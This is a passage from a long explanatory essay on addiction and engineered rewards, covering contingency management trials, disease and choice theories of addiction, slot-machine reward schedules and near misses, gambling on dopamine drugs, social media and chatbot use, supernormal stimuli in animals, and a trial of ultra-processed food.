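Other experiments agree better with Hart's. In *Alternative reinforcer response cost impacts cocaine choice in humans* (2012), people chose cocaine less often when the alternative took less work than the drug. *Development of a translational model to screen medications* reports that choices of intravenous cocaine varied with the dose and the amount of money on offer. What regular users must do or give up to get cocaine does seem to influence their choices, though how much depends on what else they can have.

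### Paying for clean tests

Contingency management turns this into a treatment by paying patients for objective evidence that they haven't used a drug, usually a clean urine test. The psychologist Stephen Higgins led one of the best-known trials, *Incentives improve outcome in outpatient behavioral treatment of cocaine dependence* (1994). Forty patients received the same behavioural treatment for 24 weeks. During the first 12 weeks, one group also earned vouchers, exchangeable for goods, when their urine was free of cocaine. That group averaged 11.7 weeks of continuous abstinence and 75 per cent of them completed treatment, compared with 6.0 weeks and 40 per cent in the group without vouchers.

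*Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* reviewed five meta-analyses, which together covered 84 studies and about 11,000 people. In the better-quality analyses, the effect on abstinence ($d$, the difference between the groups in standard deviations) was 0.54 at the end of treatment and 0.08 at follow-up. If outcomes follow a bell curve, about 71 per cent of paid patients do better than the average unpaid patient at the end of treatment and about 53 per cent do at follow-up, compared with the 50 per cent expected if there were no effect.

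Ginley, Pfund and colleagues (2021) are more optimistic in *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence*. They combined 23 trials and found that the odds of abstinence up to a year after payments ended were 1.22 times as high in the paid groups. If 30 per cent of the comparison patients were abstinent, about 34 per cent of the paid patients would be. This hardly differs from a $d$ of 0.08, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.16. But Ginley and colleagues have a reason to be more optimistic, since nearly half of the comparison groups received other substantial treatments.

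Payment works better for some problems than others. Among patients taking medication for opioid addiction, *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* found an effect size of 0.70 on abstinence from stimulants and 0.58 on abstinence from illicit opioids. For cannabis, *The effectiveness of psychological interventions delivered by health professionals* found that payment was no better than other active treatments at reducing the problems caused by cannabis use.

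Even a temporary effect may matter if it keeps people alive. In 2025 Lara Coughlin and colleagues compared 1,481 US veterans who started contingency management for stimulant use with 1,481 similar veterans who didn't, as NEJM Clinician describes. Fewer of those who started it died, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other illnesses, according to the Addiction Policy Forum. But the study wasn't randomized, so the veterans who enrolled may have been more determined to recover.

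The fading of the effect doesn't tell us whether addiction is a choice or a disease, because both views predict it. People who choose to use drugs should use more when abstinence is no longer rewarded, and patients with a chronic disease should get worse when treatment stops, as people with high blood pressure do when they stop taking their pills.

### Disease, choice, learning and reasons

Alan Leshner, then head of the US drug-research institute NIDA, declared in 1997 that addiction is a brain disease. At the time, many people thought that drug users had brought their misery on themselves and that doctors had no duty to help them. Nora Volkow, George Koob and Thomas McLellan restated Leshner's position in 2016. *Addiction and Moralization* quotes their definition of addiction as the severe, chronic stage of substance use disorder, in which people lose much of their self-control and take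 a drug compulsively despite wanting to stop. Volkow and her colleagues attribute these symptoms to the changes in reward, stress and control circuits described earlier.

*Addiction as a brain disease revised* (Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues, 2021) defends a more modest version of the disease view. They say that people with addiction can choose well much or even most of the time, but changes in the brain make them more likely to choose badly, even when better options are available. In their view, the disease doesn't have to be incurable or follow a fixed course.

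The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy went to the opposite extreme in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). Their user looks ahead and chooses whatever is best over a lifetime, given how much the future matters to them. Past use makes present use more valuable, even though it makes life worse overall. A toy version shows how both can be true:

$$u_t = c_t(3 + S_t) - 2S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = 0.8\,S_t + c_t$$

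Here $u_t$ is how good day $t$ is, $c_t$ is 1 if the person uses the drug that day and 0 if not, and $S_t$ is the accumulated effect of past use, a fifth of which wears off each day. For a first-time user, $S$ is 0, so a dose adds 3 to the day. Daily use eventually brings $S$ to 5. A dose then adds 8, but this only raises the day from −10 to −2.

If the daily user quits for good, the bad days add up to −50 before the daily score returns to 0. If the user carries on, the score is −2 every day for ever. Quitting is better than carrying on for a patient person, but worse for anyone who values each day less than about 95 per cent as much as the day before. The theory also implies that a tax announced for next year should reduce use now, because today's dose would make next year's expensive doses more tempting.

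Gene Heyman, whose remission figures appeared earlier, also treats addiction as a problem of choice, but describes a user who doesn't look that far ahead. In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), people can compare either single days or whole ways of living. Suppose that a day with the drug is worth 12 and a day without it is worth 10, and that each use in the last ten days lowers both figures by 1. On any given day, using is worth 2 more than not using. But a person who uses every day ends up with days worth 2, while one who never uses has days worth 10. Someone who chooses one day at a time can therefore end up using every day without any malfunction.

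Marc Lewis, a neuroscientist who was once addicted to drugs, accepts that addiction changes the brain but thinks the changes come about through learning. *Beyond the brain circuit*, a 2026 review, broadly agrees with Lewis and concludes that a brain that has adapted to drugs can adapt again in different conditions. *Fifty years at the addiction bench and bedside*, from October 2026, similarly calls addiction an "acquired adaptive brain state", though it warns that "adaptive" here does not mean healthy or chosen.

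The philosopher Hanna Pickard doubts that one theory can explain addiction in everyone. In *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026), she asks why people keep using drugs when this is plainly against their own good, and argues that one reason, for some, is that being an addict has become part of who they are. Quitting would mean losing their daily routine, many of their friends and their sense of themselves. Others may use drugs to cope with distress. Satel and Lilienfeld (2014), in *Addiction and the Brain-Disease Fallacy*, also think the disease model obscures this motive.

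Pickard's evidence about identity begins with an informal study in which the psychologist Robert West asked smokers who had quit that week whether they were smokers or ex-smokers. Half said ex-smokers. Six months later, half of those were still not smoking, while everyone who had answered "smoker" had gone back to smoking. Pickard suggests that calling themselves ex-smokers helps people stay off cigarettes. But people who found the first few days easy may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers, and West's results wouldn't distinguish between the two explanations. Larger studies have since linked a non-addict identity with continued abstinence, though Pickard calls this research preliminary.

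### How the accounts fare

Addicted people respond to incentives, which rules out the idea that they literally can't do otherwise. Heilig and colleagues reply that "compulsion" never meant this in theories of addiction. That may be so, but their version gives up much of what makes the disease model sound different from a theory of choice. The opposite mistake is to treat any response to money as proof of freedom, as Econlib (2005) did in calling addiction "a free choice", since all the accounts here allow for some response to price. Becker and Murphy make the most distinctive prediction, that users respond to future prices as well as present ones, but offering someone a choice between a dose and $5 doesn't test it.

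Heyman's account is strongest in explaining recovery without treatment. People often stop when a job or a child gives them a reason to think beyond today, and they don't need medical treatment first. Lewis can explain this recovery as new learning, and Pickard as a change in a person's reasons or identity. It is hard to reconcile with a model in which addiction is always a chronic disease, but Heilig and colleagues no longer claim that it is always chronic, and many diseases resolve without treatment.

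Heilig and colleagues also question how many of these recoveries are real. In one study, people who had once met the criteria for alcohol dependence repeated the diagnostic interview after five years. The diagnosis covers a person's whole life, so it should not disappear. Yet only about 30 per cent of the women and 65 per cent of the men recruited from the community received it again, compared with 90 and 95 per cent of those recruited from treatment units. Heilig and colleagues conclude that surveys count many people who were never clearly addicted. That seems right, although surveys can also miss recoveries when people forget they were once dependent. Their evidence on opioids is stronger, with fewer than 30 per cent of surviving users having achieved stable abstinence after 10 to 30 years.

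The disease model relies heavily on differences between the brains of users and other people, but these differences do little to distinguish it from its rivals. Heilig and colleagues acknowledge that many of the structural differences also appear in other psychiatric disorders. Genes account for about half of the variation in people's risk of alcohol addiction, which is good evidence that people start out with different vulnerabilities. But learning also changes the brain, and even Becker and Murphy's $S$ would have to be stored there. To refute Lewis, a scan would have to distinguish a diseased brain from one that has thoroughly learned something harmful, and no current test can do this.

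The theory of rational addiction has the most trouble explaining why people use drugs against their own stated wishes. In Becker and Murphy's model, users may be miserable, but each dose is part of the best plan they can see, so they have no reason to beg relatives to take the drug away or to sign a contract that penalises them for using it. In Heyman's account they do have a reason, because in a calm moment they can see that they would be better off sober, but at the next opportunity they may again think only about today. Heilig and colleagues describe much the same instability as a symptom. Pickard's appeal to identity explains why someone would dread quitting, but it explains less well why Portenoy's patient pleaded with her family to limit her access to the stimulator.

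Some apparent compulsion may be ordinary impatience. *Learning Mechanisms in Alcohol Use Disorders* points out that a drink is rewarding at once while most of its harms come much later, whereas experimenters usually shock a rat immediately. A drinker who ignores the risk of liver disease in twenty years is therefore not much like a rat that keeps going despite the shocks. But impatience doesn't explain well why someone who wants to stop today drinks anyway.

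This evidence counts most against Becker and Murphy's theory, at least for people who are trying to quit. The other accounts have moved close together. Their main remaining empirical disagreement, which Heilig and colleagues identify, is whether healthy brains produce addiction by responding normally to bad circumstances, or whether an addicted person would choose worse than others even in good ones. Answering that would take studies that follow people from before their first dose and give users and non-users equally good alternatives. Pickard may also be right that the answer differs from person to person.

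### The word "disease"

Much of the remaining argument is about how to define a disease. Heilig and colleagues follow the alcohol researcher E. M. Jellinek, who wrote in 1960 that a disease is just an agreed label for a set of damaging changes in the body and the impairment that comes with them, a definition addiction easily meets. Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, applies a stricter test: a condition is a brain disease only if the fault in the brain is enough by itself to impair a person. Levy thinks whether addiction impairs someone also depends on their circumstances. Yet Levy accepts that addiction is often a disease and may always involve a malfunction in the brain, so a brain scan could not settle this dispute.

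Calling addiction a disease can still have consequences. Heilig and colleagues argue that denying that it is one makes it harder for patients to get treatment, including very effective medicines for opioid addiction. *Beyond the brain circuit* credits the disease model with reducing stigma in many settings. Levy replies that people can reject the label without blaming anyone, and that rejecting it may even lead to more compassionate and effective help. These claims about how voters, doctors and insurers react to a word need their own evidence, and they have no bearing on whether the label is accurate. Contingency management, for example, works by changing what people choose, but an insurer may be more willing to pay for it if addiction counts as a disease.

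### Being hijacked when price still matters

People often say drugs "hijack" the brain. If that means a drug takes over completely, a bookseller who chooses $5 over a dose of crack hasn't been hijacked. But a drug could distort someone's choices without making them indifferent to everything else. Suppose a user, thinking calmly, would value a dose at $2, but chooses as if it were worth $12 when it is in front of them. They will choose the dose over $5 but not over $20. Their choices vary in an orderly way with the money offered, but they still overvalue the drug by $10.

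An experimenter who sees only the choices can discover the $12 but not the $2. Detecting the distortion also requires knowing what the user wants on reflection, which Hart's experiments couldn't show for people who want to quit. His team recruited users who weren't seeking treatment, because giving cocaine to someone trying to stop would have been unethical.

Higgins's patients had sought treatment, so most of them presumably wanted to stop using cocaine. They averaged six weeks of continuous abstinence without vouchers and almost twice that with vouchers for ordinary goods. If a voucher could outweigh their craving, it can't have been irresistible, but many of them evidently needed the vouchers to do what they already wanted to do.

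## Studies of gambling machines and other engineered reward schedules

Some people keep gambling after losing their savings and families to it, even though gambling involves no drug or electrical stimulation of the brain. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, groups gambling disorder with addictions to alcohol and other drugs. A diagnosis requires at least four of nine criteria within 12 months, according to *Gambling disorder in a university hospital setting*.

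### Why irregular rewards keep people playing

A reinforcement schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn a reward. On a fixed-ratio schedule, a rat might get a pellet after every tenth press. On a variable-ratio schedule, it gets one after ten presses on average, but the number changes each time. Animals on a fixed ratio usually pause after each pellet. On a variable ratio they press fast and steadily, because the next press may earn a pellet.

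A variable schedule also makes it harder to tell when the rewards have stopped. A rat that has always got a pellet on the tenth press could notice the change by the eleventh. But if each press has a one-in-ten chance of delivering a pellet, 20 presses in a row will produce nothing 12 per cent of the time. The rat would have to press 44 times without a pellet before the chance of such a run fell below 1 per cent.

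Slot machines work in much the same way, except that they charge for every response. Suppose a machine costs £1 a spin and pays like this:

| Outcome | Chance | Payout | Average payout per spin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% | £0 | 0p |
| Small return | 20% | 50p | 10p |
| Win | 10% | £4 | 40p |
| Big win | 1% | £40 | 40p |

The hit rate, or share of spins that pay anything, is 31 per cent. The return to player, or share of stakes paid back in the long run, is 90 per cent, so a £1 spin costs the player 10p on average. At 600 spins an hour, the expected loss is £60 an hour. Because so much of the payout comes from rare big wins, about a quarter of players would still be ahead after one hour, but only about 3 per cent would be ahead after ten.

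A player who judges this machine by one or two evenings could easily misjudge its price. *The Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling* (Wardle, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2024) lists this uncertainty about price among the features that set gambling apart from ordinary goods. Another is that gambling has no bodily limit like those on how much a person can eat or how much alcohol they can drink.

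An irregular reward schedule can't fully explain gambling addiction. Fishing also rewards people irregularly, and most people who play slot machines don't develop a gambling problem.

### Near misses

In 1953 the psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested that near misses, losing spins that look close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon, help keep people playing slot machines. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009), in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, used a simplified slot machine to test how near misses feel to 40 volunteers. The volunteer chose which picture to play on some spins, and the computer chose on others. The reel stopped on that picture one time in six, which won 50p, and one position away, a near miss, two times in six.

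When volunteers had chosen the picture themselves, near misses felt less pleasant than clear misses but gave them a stronger desire to keep playing. Near misses did not have this motivating effect when the computer had chosen the picture. Clark and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 other people. Near misses produced more activity than clear misses in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, and in the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body. Both regions also responded to wins.

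This looks like the split between wanting and liking seen in drug studies, but Clark and colleagues offer a different explanation. In target practice, a near miss is a sign of improvement, so it makes sense to value it. On a slot machine it means nothing, but players may still take it as a sign that they are improving. That would explain why it mattered who chose the picture.

The evidence that near misses make people play for longer, rather than just want to, is poor. *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviews it. In one of the most cited experiments, Kassinove and Schare gave three groups near misses on 15, 30 or 45 per cent of spins, then removed both the wins and the near misses. The groups went on to play 5.9, 10.3 and 6.7 more spins on average, so a rate of 30 per cent seemed to prolong play most. But the numbers varied so much within each group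 that a few very persistent players could have produced the difference. Another research team ran three similar experiments and found an effect in only one, where 66 per cent prolonged play most.

Another much-cited experiment did find that near misses prolonged play, but it put a near miss before every win. A near miss therefore meant a 75 per cent chance of winning on the next spin, which isn't true of real machines. Records of 36 people playing electronic roulette in a casino showed no effect of near misses on how long they played or how many bets they placed.

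Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests, and neither pigeons nor people persisted longer after near misses than after other losses. The method may be too insensitive to detect a real effect, because in a further experiment the pigeons clearly learned that one picture meant food, yet that picture didn't keep them responding once the food stopped. Even so, *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette* (2026) overstates the evidence by presenting the 30 per cent result as established.

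### Losses presented as wins

Many modern machines let people bet on several lines at once. *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play* gives the example of a player who bets 1 cent on each of 20 lines and gets 15 cents back. The player has lost 5 cents, but the machine plays sounds and animations much like those for a win. On the £1 machine above, the 50p returns are losses of this kind, and they raise the hit rate from 11 to 31 per cent.

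In 2010, Mike Dixon and colleagues tested how novices react to these disguised losses. They measured skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. Skin conductance was as high after disguised losses as after real wins, and higher than after ordinary losses, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*.

Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020), in *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, changed the sound instead of the money. Players normally pause longer after a win before spinning again. When disguised losses came with a negative sound, the pauses after them became more like those after ordinary losses. A learner that counted only money would have reacted the same way whatever the sound, so the sound was evidently part of the reward for these players. Neither experiment shows that disguised losses cause addiction.

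### Speed and "the zone"

Playing the £1 machine at 300 spins an hour instead of 600 would halve the expected loss to £30. Wardle and colleagues associate fast, intensive games with a higher risk of harm, but people who already gamble heavily may prefer fast games, so the association doesn't show how much harm speed causes.

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll interviewed machine gamblers in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). The gamblers described a "machine zone" in which time, money and other people seemed to disappear. Some said they no longer played to win, and wanted money mainly to stay in the zone longer. Psychologists have since called this absorbed state "dark flow".

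Interviews can't show how common the zone is, or whether the machines cause people's problems or attract people who already want to escape something. But if these gamblers described their motives correctly, they were getting the feeling they had come for rather than simply failing to make money, though many of them could not afford what they spent.

### Gambling on dopamine drugs

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine cells, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors whatever the patient is doing. Comparing patients on and off these drugs is the closest thing to a natural experiment on reward chemistry in people.

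Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about four kinds of compulsive behaviour and reported the results in 2010. The overall rates in the table come from Penn Medicine, and the rates for each behaviour come from MDedge's report on an earlier presentation of the study.

| Current problem | On agonists | Not on agonists |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
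| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| Any of the four | 17.1% | 6.9% |

Doctors had decided who got the drugs, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A drug manufacturer supported the study, as NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders* notes, though a manufacturer is unlikely to have wanted this result.

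Later studies make it more likely that the drugs are responsible. In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found impulse control disorders in 15.4 per cent of patients taking agonists and 6.9 per cent of those not taking them. The rate among users rose over two years. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders* reports that the risk in Spain increased with the dose.

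In a European survey, *The Parkinson’s Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, most of these behaviours were more common among current users of agonists than among people who had stopped taking them. The difference is especially informative because doctors tend to stop the drugs in patients who develop compulsions, so former users should include many who once had them. It also fits the case of the lifelong miser whose gambling ended when his doctors took him off pergolide, one of these drugs.

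It isn't clear how agonists have this effect. One possibility is that dopamine normally dips after a loss, and a drug that keeps stimulating the receptors hides the dip. Patients would then learn less from losing, much as the animals did after cocaine or amphetamine.

The same kind of drug leads one patient to gamble and another to shop, so it seems to strengthen the pull of rewards a person already encounters. In the European survey, 9.4 per cent of patients also took their Parkinson's medicine compulsively. But about five in six of Weintraub's patients on agonists had none of the four problems. In Spain, patients who developed compulsions were more likely to have had such problems before.

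### How common gambling problems are, and who pays

Tran, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *The prevalence of gambling and problematic gambling*, combined 366 samples from around the world. They estimated that 46.2 per cent of adults had gambled in the past year and that 1.41 per cent had a serious problem, which is about 3 per cent of those who gambled. Among people who played online casino games or slots, 15.8 per cent had a serious problem. Online games may be more addictive, but people with a gambling problem may also seek them out.

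Wardle and colleagues estimate that about 80 million adults worldwide have gambling disorder or problematic gambling, and that 448.7 million experience "any risk" gambling. The second figure includes anyone who has occasionally had even one symptom or bad consequence, so it is not an estimate of how many people are addicted.

In Great Britain, 2.4 per cent of adults had a gambling problem in 2025, down from 2.7 per cent in 2024, according to SBC News (2026). The survey counts people as having a gambling problem if they score 8 or more out of 27 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, which asks nine questions about behaviour and harm.

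People with gambling problems supply a large share of the industry's income. Fiedler, Kairouz and colleagues compared surveys from France, Québec and Germany, and counted people with moderate as well as severe problems (*Gambling Spending and Its Concentration on Problem Gamblers*, 2019). Volberg reports on Connecticut (*2023 CT Problem Gambling Prevalence Survey*, 2024).

| Place | People with gambling problems | Their share of gambling revenue |
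|---|---|---|
| France | 4.8% of gamblers | 40% |
| Québec | 2.7% of gamblers | 31% |
| Germany | 4.6% of gamblers | 32% |
| Connecticut | 1.8% of adults | 21.5% |

The share of gambling revenue that comes from problem gamblers depends heavily on the game. In Québec, they made up 8.7 per cent of slot-machine players but provided 76 per cent of the revenue, so the average problem gambler spent about 34 times as much as the average other player. In France, they provided 41 per cent of slot-machine revenue. In Connecticut, they provided 51 per cent of sports-betting revenue but only 12 per cent of lottery revenue.

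All these figures rely on what people say they spend, and the Québec slot-machine figure comes from fewer than 100 problem gamblers. Only 12 per cent of the people approached in Connecticut responded. The World Health Organization's *Gambling* (2024) attributes a higher share of losses, about 60 per cent, to people who gamble at "harmful levels".

### A reward that someone else adjusts

Nobody profits each time a patient with an electrode presses for stimulation, though the patient may crave more current. The neurologist in Tübingen could refuse his patient a higher setting without losing anything. A gambling company, however, usually earns more when a customer plays for longer. Wardle and colleagues point out that online operators have detailed data on their customers and can use it to tailor games and marketing, while customers often lack basic information such as the price.

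A company could make its games more addictive without intending to. Suppose it tries two versions of a game and keeps the one that earns more. If 40 per cent of its revenue comes from people who can't stop, a version that keeps those people playing longer has a good chance of earning more, even if everyone else likes it slightly less. After many trials, the game could become very good at exploiting a weakness in players that none of its designers had thought about.

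Incentives alone don't show how often this happens, and measuring it directly would require the companies' own records. Not all of this revenue indicates harm, because most customers lose modest sums and presumably enjoy themselves. But unlike an electrode, gambling keeps changing through this kind of trial and error.

### Games, social media and chatbots

Companies that make video games and social media can run the same kinds of trials, with time or attention in place of money wagered. Whether their products are addictive is less settled. The World Health Organization's diagnostic manual, the ICD-11, includes gaming disorder. The DSM-5 lists internet gaming disorder only as a condition for further study, and neither manual includes social media addiction.

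Critics object that researchers are labelling ordinary enthusiasm as addiction. Liam Satchell and colleagues made this point in a satirical 2020 study by rewording questions from social media addiction scales to ask about spending time with friends in person. The usual scoring methods classed 69 per cent of their 807 respondents as addicted to their friends.

This is a strong objection to questionnaires that count strong interest or frequent thoughts as symptoms. It has less force against the ICD-11's definition of gambling disorder, which requires that a person has impaired control over gambling, puts it ahead of the rest of life and continues despite harm. Someone who plays a game for six hours a day, enjoys it and keeps up with work and friends would not meet an equivalent standard for gaming.

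Experiments in which people give up social media suggest that it is a modest problem for the average user. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Deactivation freed about an hour a day and raised their well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to put about 54 per cent of them above the average person who had stayed on. Several weeks after the experiment, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group, so some of their earlier use was probably habit that they didn't miss much. But an average can hide a small group who are badly affected, and people who could not bear to leave Facebook were unlikely to take part.

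There is even less evidence on AI companions. In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different ways of talking to ChatGPT for four weeks. The heaviest users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But people chose how much to use it, so the link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots more.

In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's mental health by designing their services to be addictive. She said she had become addicted to them as a child. The verdict was for $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June a judge refused to overturn it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026).

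YouTube and Meta both appealed the verdict in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict concerns the harm to one user, so it is little evidence of how many others are addicted. But it shows that a company can be held responsible for how it designs a reward, even when the user chose to keep coming back.

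## Supernormal stimuli, evolutionary mismatch and hedonic adaptation

Slot machines trigger responses that people had long before the machines existed. Artificial objects also fool birds, fish and insects. Biologists call an object a supernormal stimulus if it triggers a response more strongly than the natural thing the response evolved for.

### Eggs, beaks and beer bottles

The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (1948) that an animal's inborn responses depend on only a few features of its surroundings. A robin defending its territory attacked a tuft of red feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with no red on its breast. Male sticklebacks courted a crude dummy with a swollen belly more keenly than a real but dead female with a normal belly. Tinbergen also found that the effects of different features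 add up. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* points out that an object combining several of these features can therefore be more attractive than almost anything in nature.

Gulls will sit on rounded objects of many sizes. In Tinbergen's tests, they accepted blue, yellow, black and white dummy eggs equally well, but with a red one they repeatedly started to sit down and then pecked at it. Tinbergen's 1951 book *The Study of Instinct* describes an oystercatcher that tried to sit on a giant dummy egg instead of its own. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, Tinbergen's former student Gerard Baerends later painted about 200 dummy eggs, made others that were square or gigantic, and took them to a gull colony on the island of Terschelling. The gulls tended to prefer eggs larger than their own.

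The most famous of these experiments needed correcting. Herring gull chicks beg by pecking at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and textbooks say that Tinbergen used cardboard heads to prove that they prefer red. In his original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch. Machteld (2013), a former student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, describes how ten Cate compared the old data sheets with Tinbergen's publications. Tinbergen had shown the red patch more often than the others. He later blamed this for the odd result and adjusted his figures, but he never ran the experiment properly. Ten Cate's group ran both versions in 2009. The chicks preferred red when the group showed all the colours equally often, but not when it showed red more often. This confirmed Tinbergen's conclusion, which for decades had rested partly on his own guess.

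Another classic result has held up less well. Tinbergen and Konrad Lorenz reported that young birds fled from a cardboard shape when it moved with its short end forward, like a hawk, but not when it moved the other way, like a goose. Wolfgang Schleidt later found that young turkeys were most alarmed by whichever shape they had seen least often, a response that doesn't require an inborn picture of a hawk.

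Gull chicks also peck faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes than at a parent's bill. According to *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009), Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck, who discovered this in 1950, thought the response was adapted to the angle from which a newly hatched chick sees the bill. If so, the rod looks exaggerated to us but may be close to what a crouching chick normally sees. Ross-Smith also found that inexperienced chicks peck at many different things and quickly adjust this inborn response as they learn.

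Wild animals can encounter supernormal stimuli outside experiments. In September 1981, at Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw some male jewel beetles trying to mate with beer bottles, according to Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. The bottles were brown and shiny, with small bumps in the glass, much like a female's back. Gwynne and Rentz set out four more on open ground. Within half an hour two of them had attracted beetles, and six males mounted the bottles in all. According to KUNC's *The love that dared not speak its name* (2013), none left until the researchers removed it, and one beetle stayed on while ants bit his genitals.

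The 1983 paper is short and its test was very small. Because there were no females beside the bottles, the test shows that males will court a bottle but not that they prefer bottles to females. Still, the males' behavior is one of the clearest cases of an animal pursuing a proxy reward (a cue or feeling that usually goes with something useful) despite great harm to itself and no benefit.

Exaggerating a stimulus doesn't always strengthen the response. The begging calls of a cuckoo chick can make reed warblers bring it far more food than they would bring one of their own chicks. But *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when experimenters played such calls to barn swallows, which cuckoos seldom use as hosts, the males fed their young less often.

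### Why the preference has no upper limit

Suppose that larger eggs are more likely to hatch, and that every egg a bird ever meets is between 40 and 60 millimetres long. One bird prefers the larger of any two eggs. Another does the same but rejects anything over 60 millimetres. They would behave differently if offered a dummy egg 100 millimetres long, but they behave identically in every natural nest. Natural selection therefore cannot favour the second bird, because a limit evolves only if animals that lack it sometimes have fewer surviving offspring as a result.

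*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* tested a small African fish that shelters in empty snail shells. It offered the fish printed replicas, the most extreme of which were three standard deviations above average. (If shells follow a bell curve, about one in 740 would be that extreme.) The most common preference was open-ended, meaning that the fish liked the most exaggerated replicas best. These shapes could occur in nature, so the experiment didn't quite test a supernormal stimulus. But it suggests that a limitless preference can do the fish little harm, because real shells that extreme are so rare.

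The paper adds a second possible reason. If choosing something slightly too small reduces an animal's fitness more than choosing something slightly too large, selection will push the preference past the ideal size.

A supernormal stimulus reaches the brain through the senses, unlike stimulation from an implanted wire. But the cue no longer indicates what it used to, and the animal responds to it anyway.

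### Drugs as false signals

An evolutionary mismatch occurs when a trait that helped an animal's ancestors becomes harmful in new surroundings. It is easy to suggest human examples but hard to test them. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* mentions dolls and teddy bears, which exaggerate the proportions of a baby. It also reports that children who have never been to a tropical savannah pick it from photographs as the best place to live, perhaps because humans evolved there. Adults like familiar landscapes about as much, however, so experience can evidently produce a preference as strong as any inborn one.

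Randolph Nesse and Kent Berridge applied the idea to drugs in *Psychoactive Drug Use in Evolutionary Perspective* (1997). In their account, good feelings evolved to mark things that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A drug that produces such a feeling gives a false signal of that benefit. They particularly blame purified drugs and direct routes into the body, such as injection, which are evolutionarily new and bypass the systems that normally evaluate what a person takes in. Because the false signal affects wanting as well as liking, people may keep using a drug that no longer gives them pleasure. Drugs that block bad feelings carry a different risk, since pain and anxiety are often useful warnings.

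Hagen, Roulette and Sullivan (2013), in *Explaining Human Recreational Use of ‘pesticides’*, reject the claim that drugs hijack the brain. Nicotine and most other popular drugs are plant poisons or close chemical relatives of them. Plants evolved these poisons to deter animals from eating them, so it's odd that they are rewarding at all. They also trigger nearly all of the body's defences against toxins, which means the body correctly identifies them as poisons. Hagen and colleagues propose that humans evolved to regulate their intake of these poisons, taking some when the benefits outweighed the harm. An earlier paper, *Revealing the paradox of drug reward in human evolution*, disputes that drugs are new to our species and suggests that one such benefit is that plant toxins kill parasites.

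The regulation theory could explain why drug use varies with age and sex. Many plant toxins can harm a developing body or a fetus, so children, and to a lesser extent women of childbearing age, should have evolved to avoid them. Drug use rises steeply after childhood, and men use most drugs more than women do. But parents, laws and social disapproval would produce much the same pattern, so the theory needs evidence that these influences can't explain.

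The paradox is less of a problem for Nesse and Berridge than it seems. The worst threats to a plant are mostly insects. If a poison that kills caterpillars also happens to release dopamine in large mammals, the plant gains nothing from this effect and may lose very little. The effect can be an accident that persisted because selection against it was weak.

The two theories also conflict less over the drugs that do the most damage. Even if our ancestors learned to regulate their intake of the nicotine or cocaine in a leaf, they never encountered crack or syringes. Regulation could work at the old concentrations and fail at the new ones, just as a gull's preference works for real eggs but can fail with artificial ones. Hagen and colleagues add a reason to expect most users to limit themselves, and surveys of drug use broadly support this. Alcohol fits their theory poorly because it comes from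 yeast rather than a plant's defences.

### Food that people eat too much of

Food allows a more direct test, because researchers can feed people different diets and measure their weight. Kevin Hall and colleagues tested ultra-processed food, industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals, in a 2019 trial. Twenty adults lived on a hospital ward for 28 days. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and could eat as much as they liked. The meals on offer were matched for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, as *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* describes.

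The review *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports that people ate 508 more kilocalories a day on an ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. The extra calories came from carbohydrate and fat, not protein. People gained 0.9 kilograms in two weeks on the ultra-processed diet and lost 0.9 kilograms on the comparison diet.

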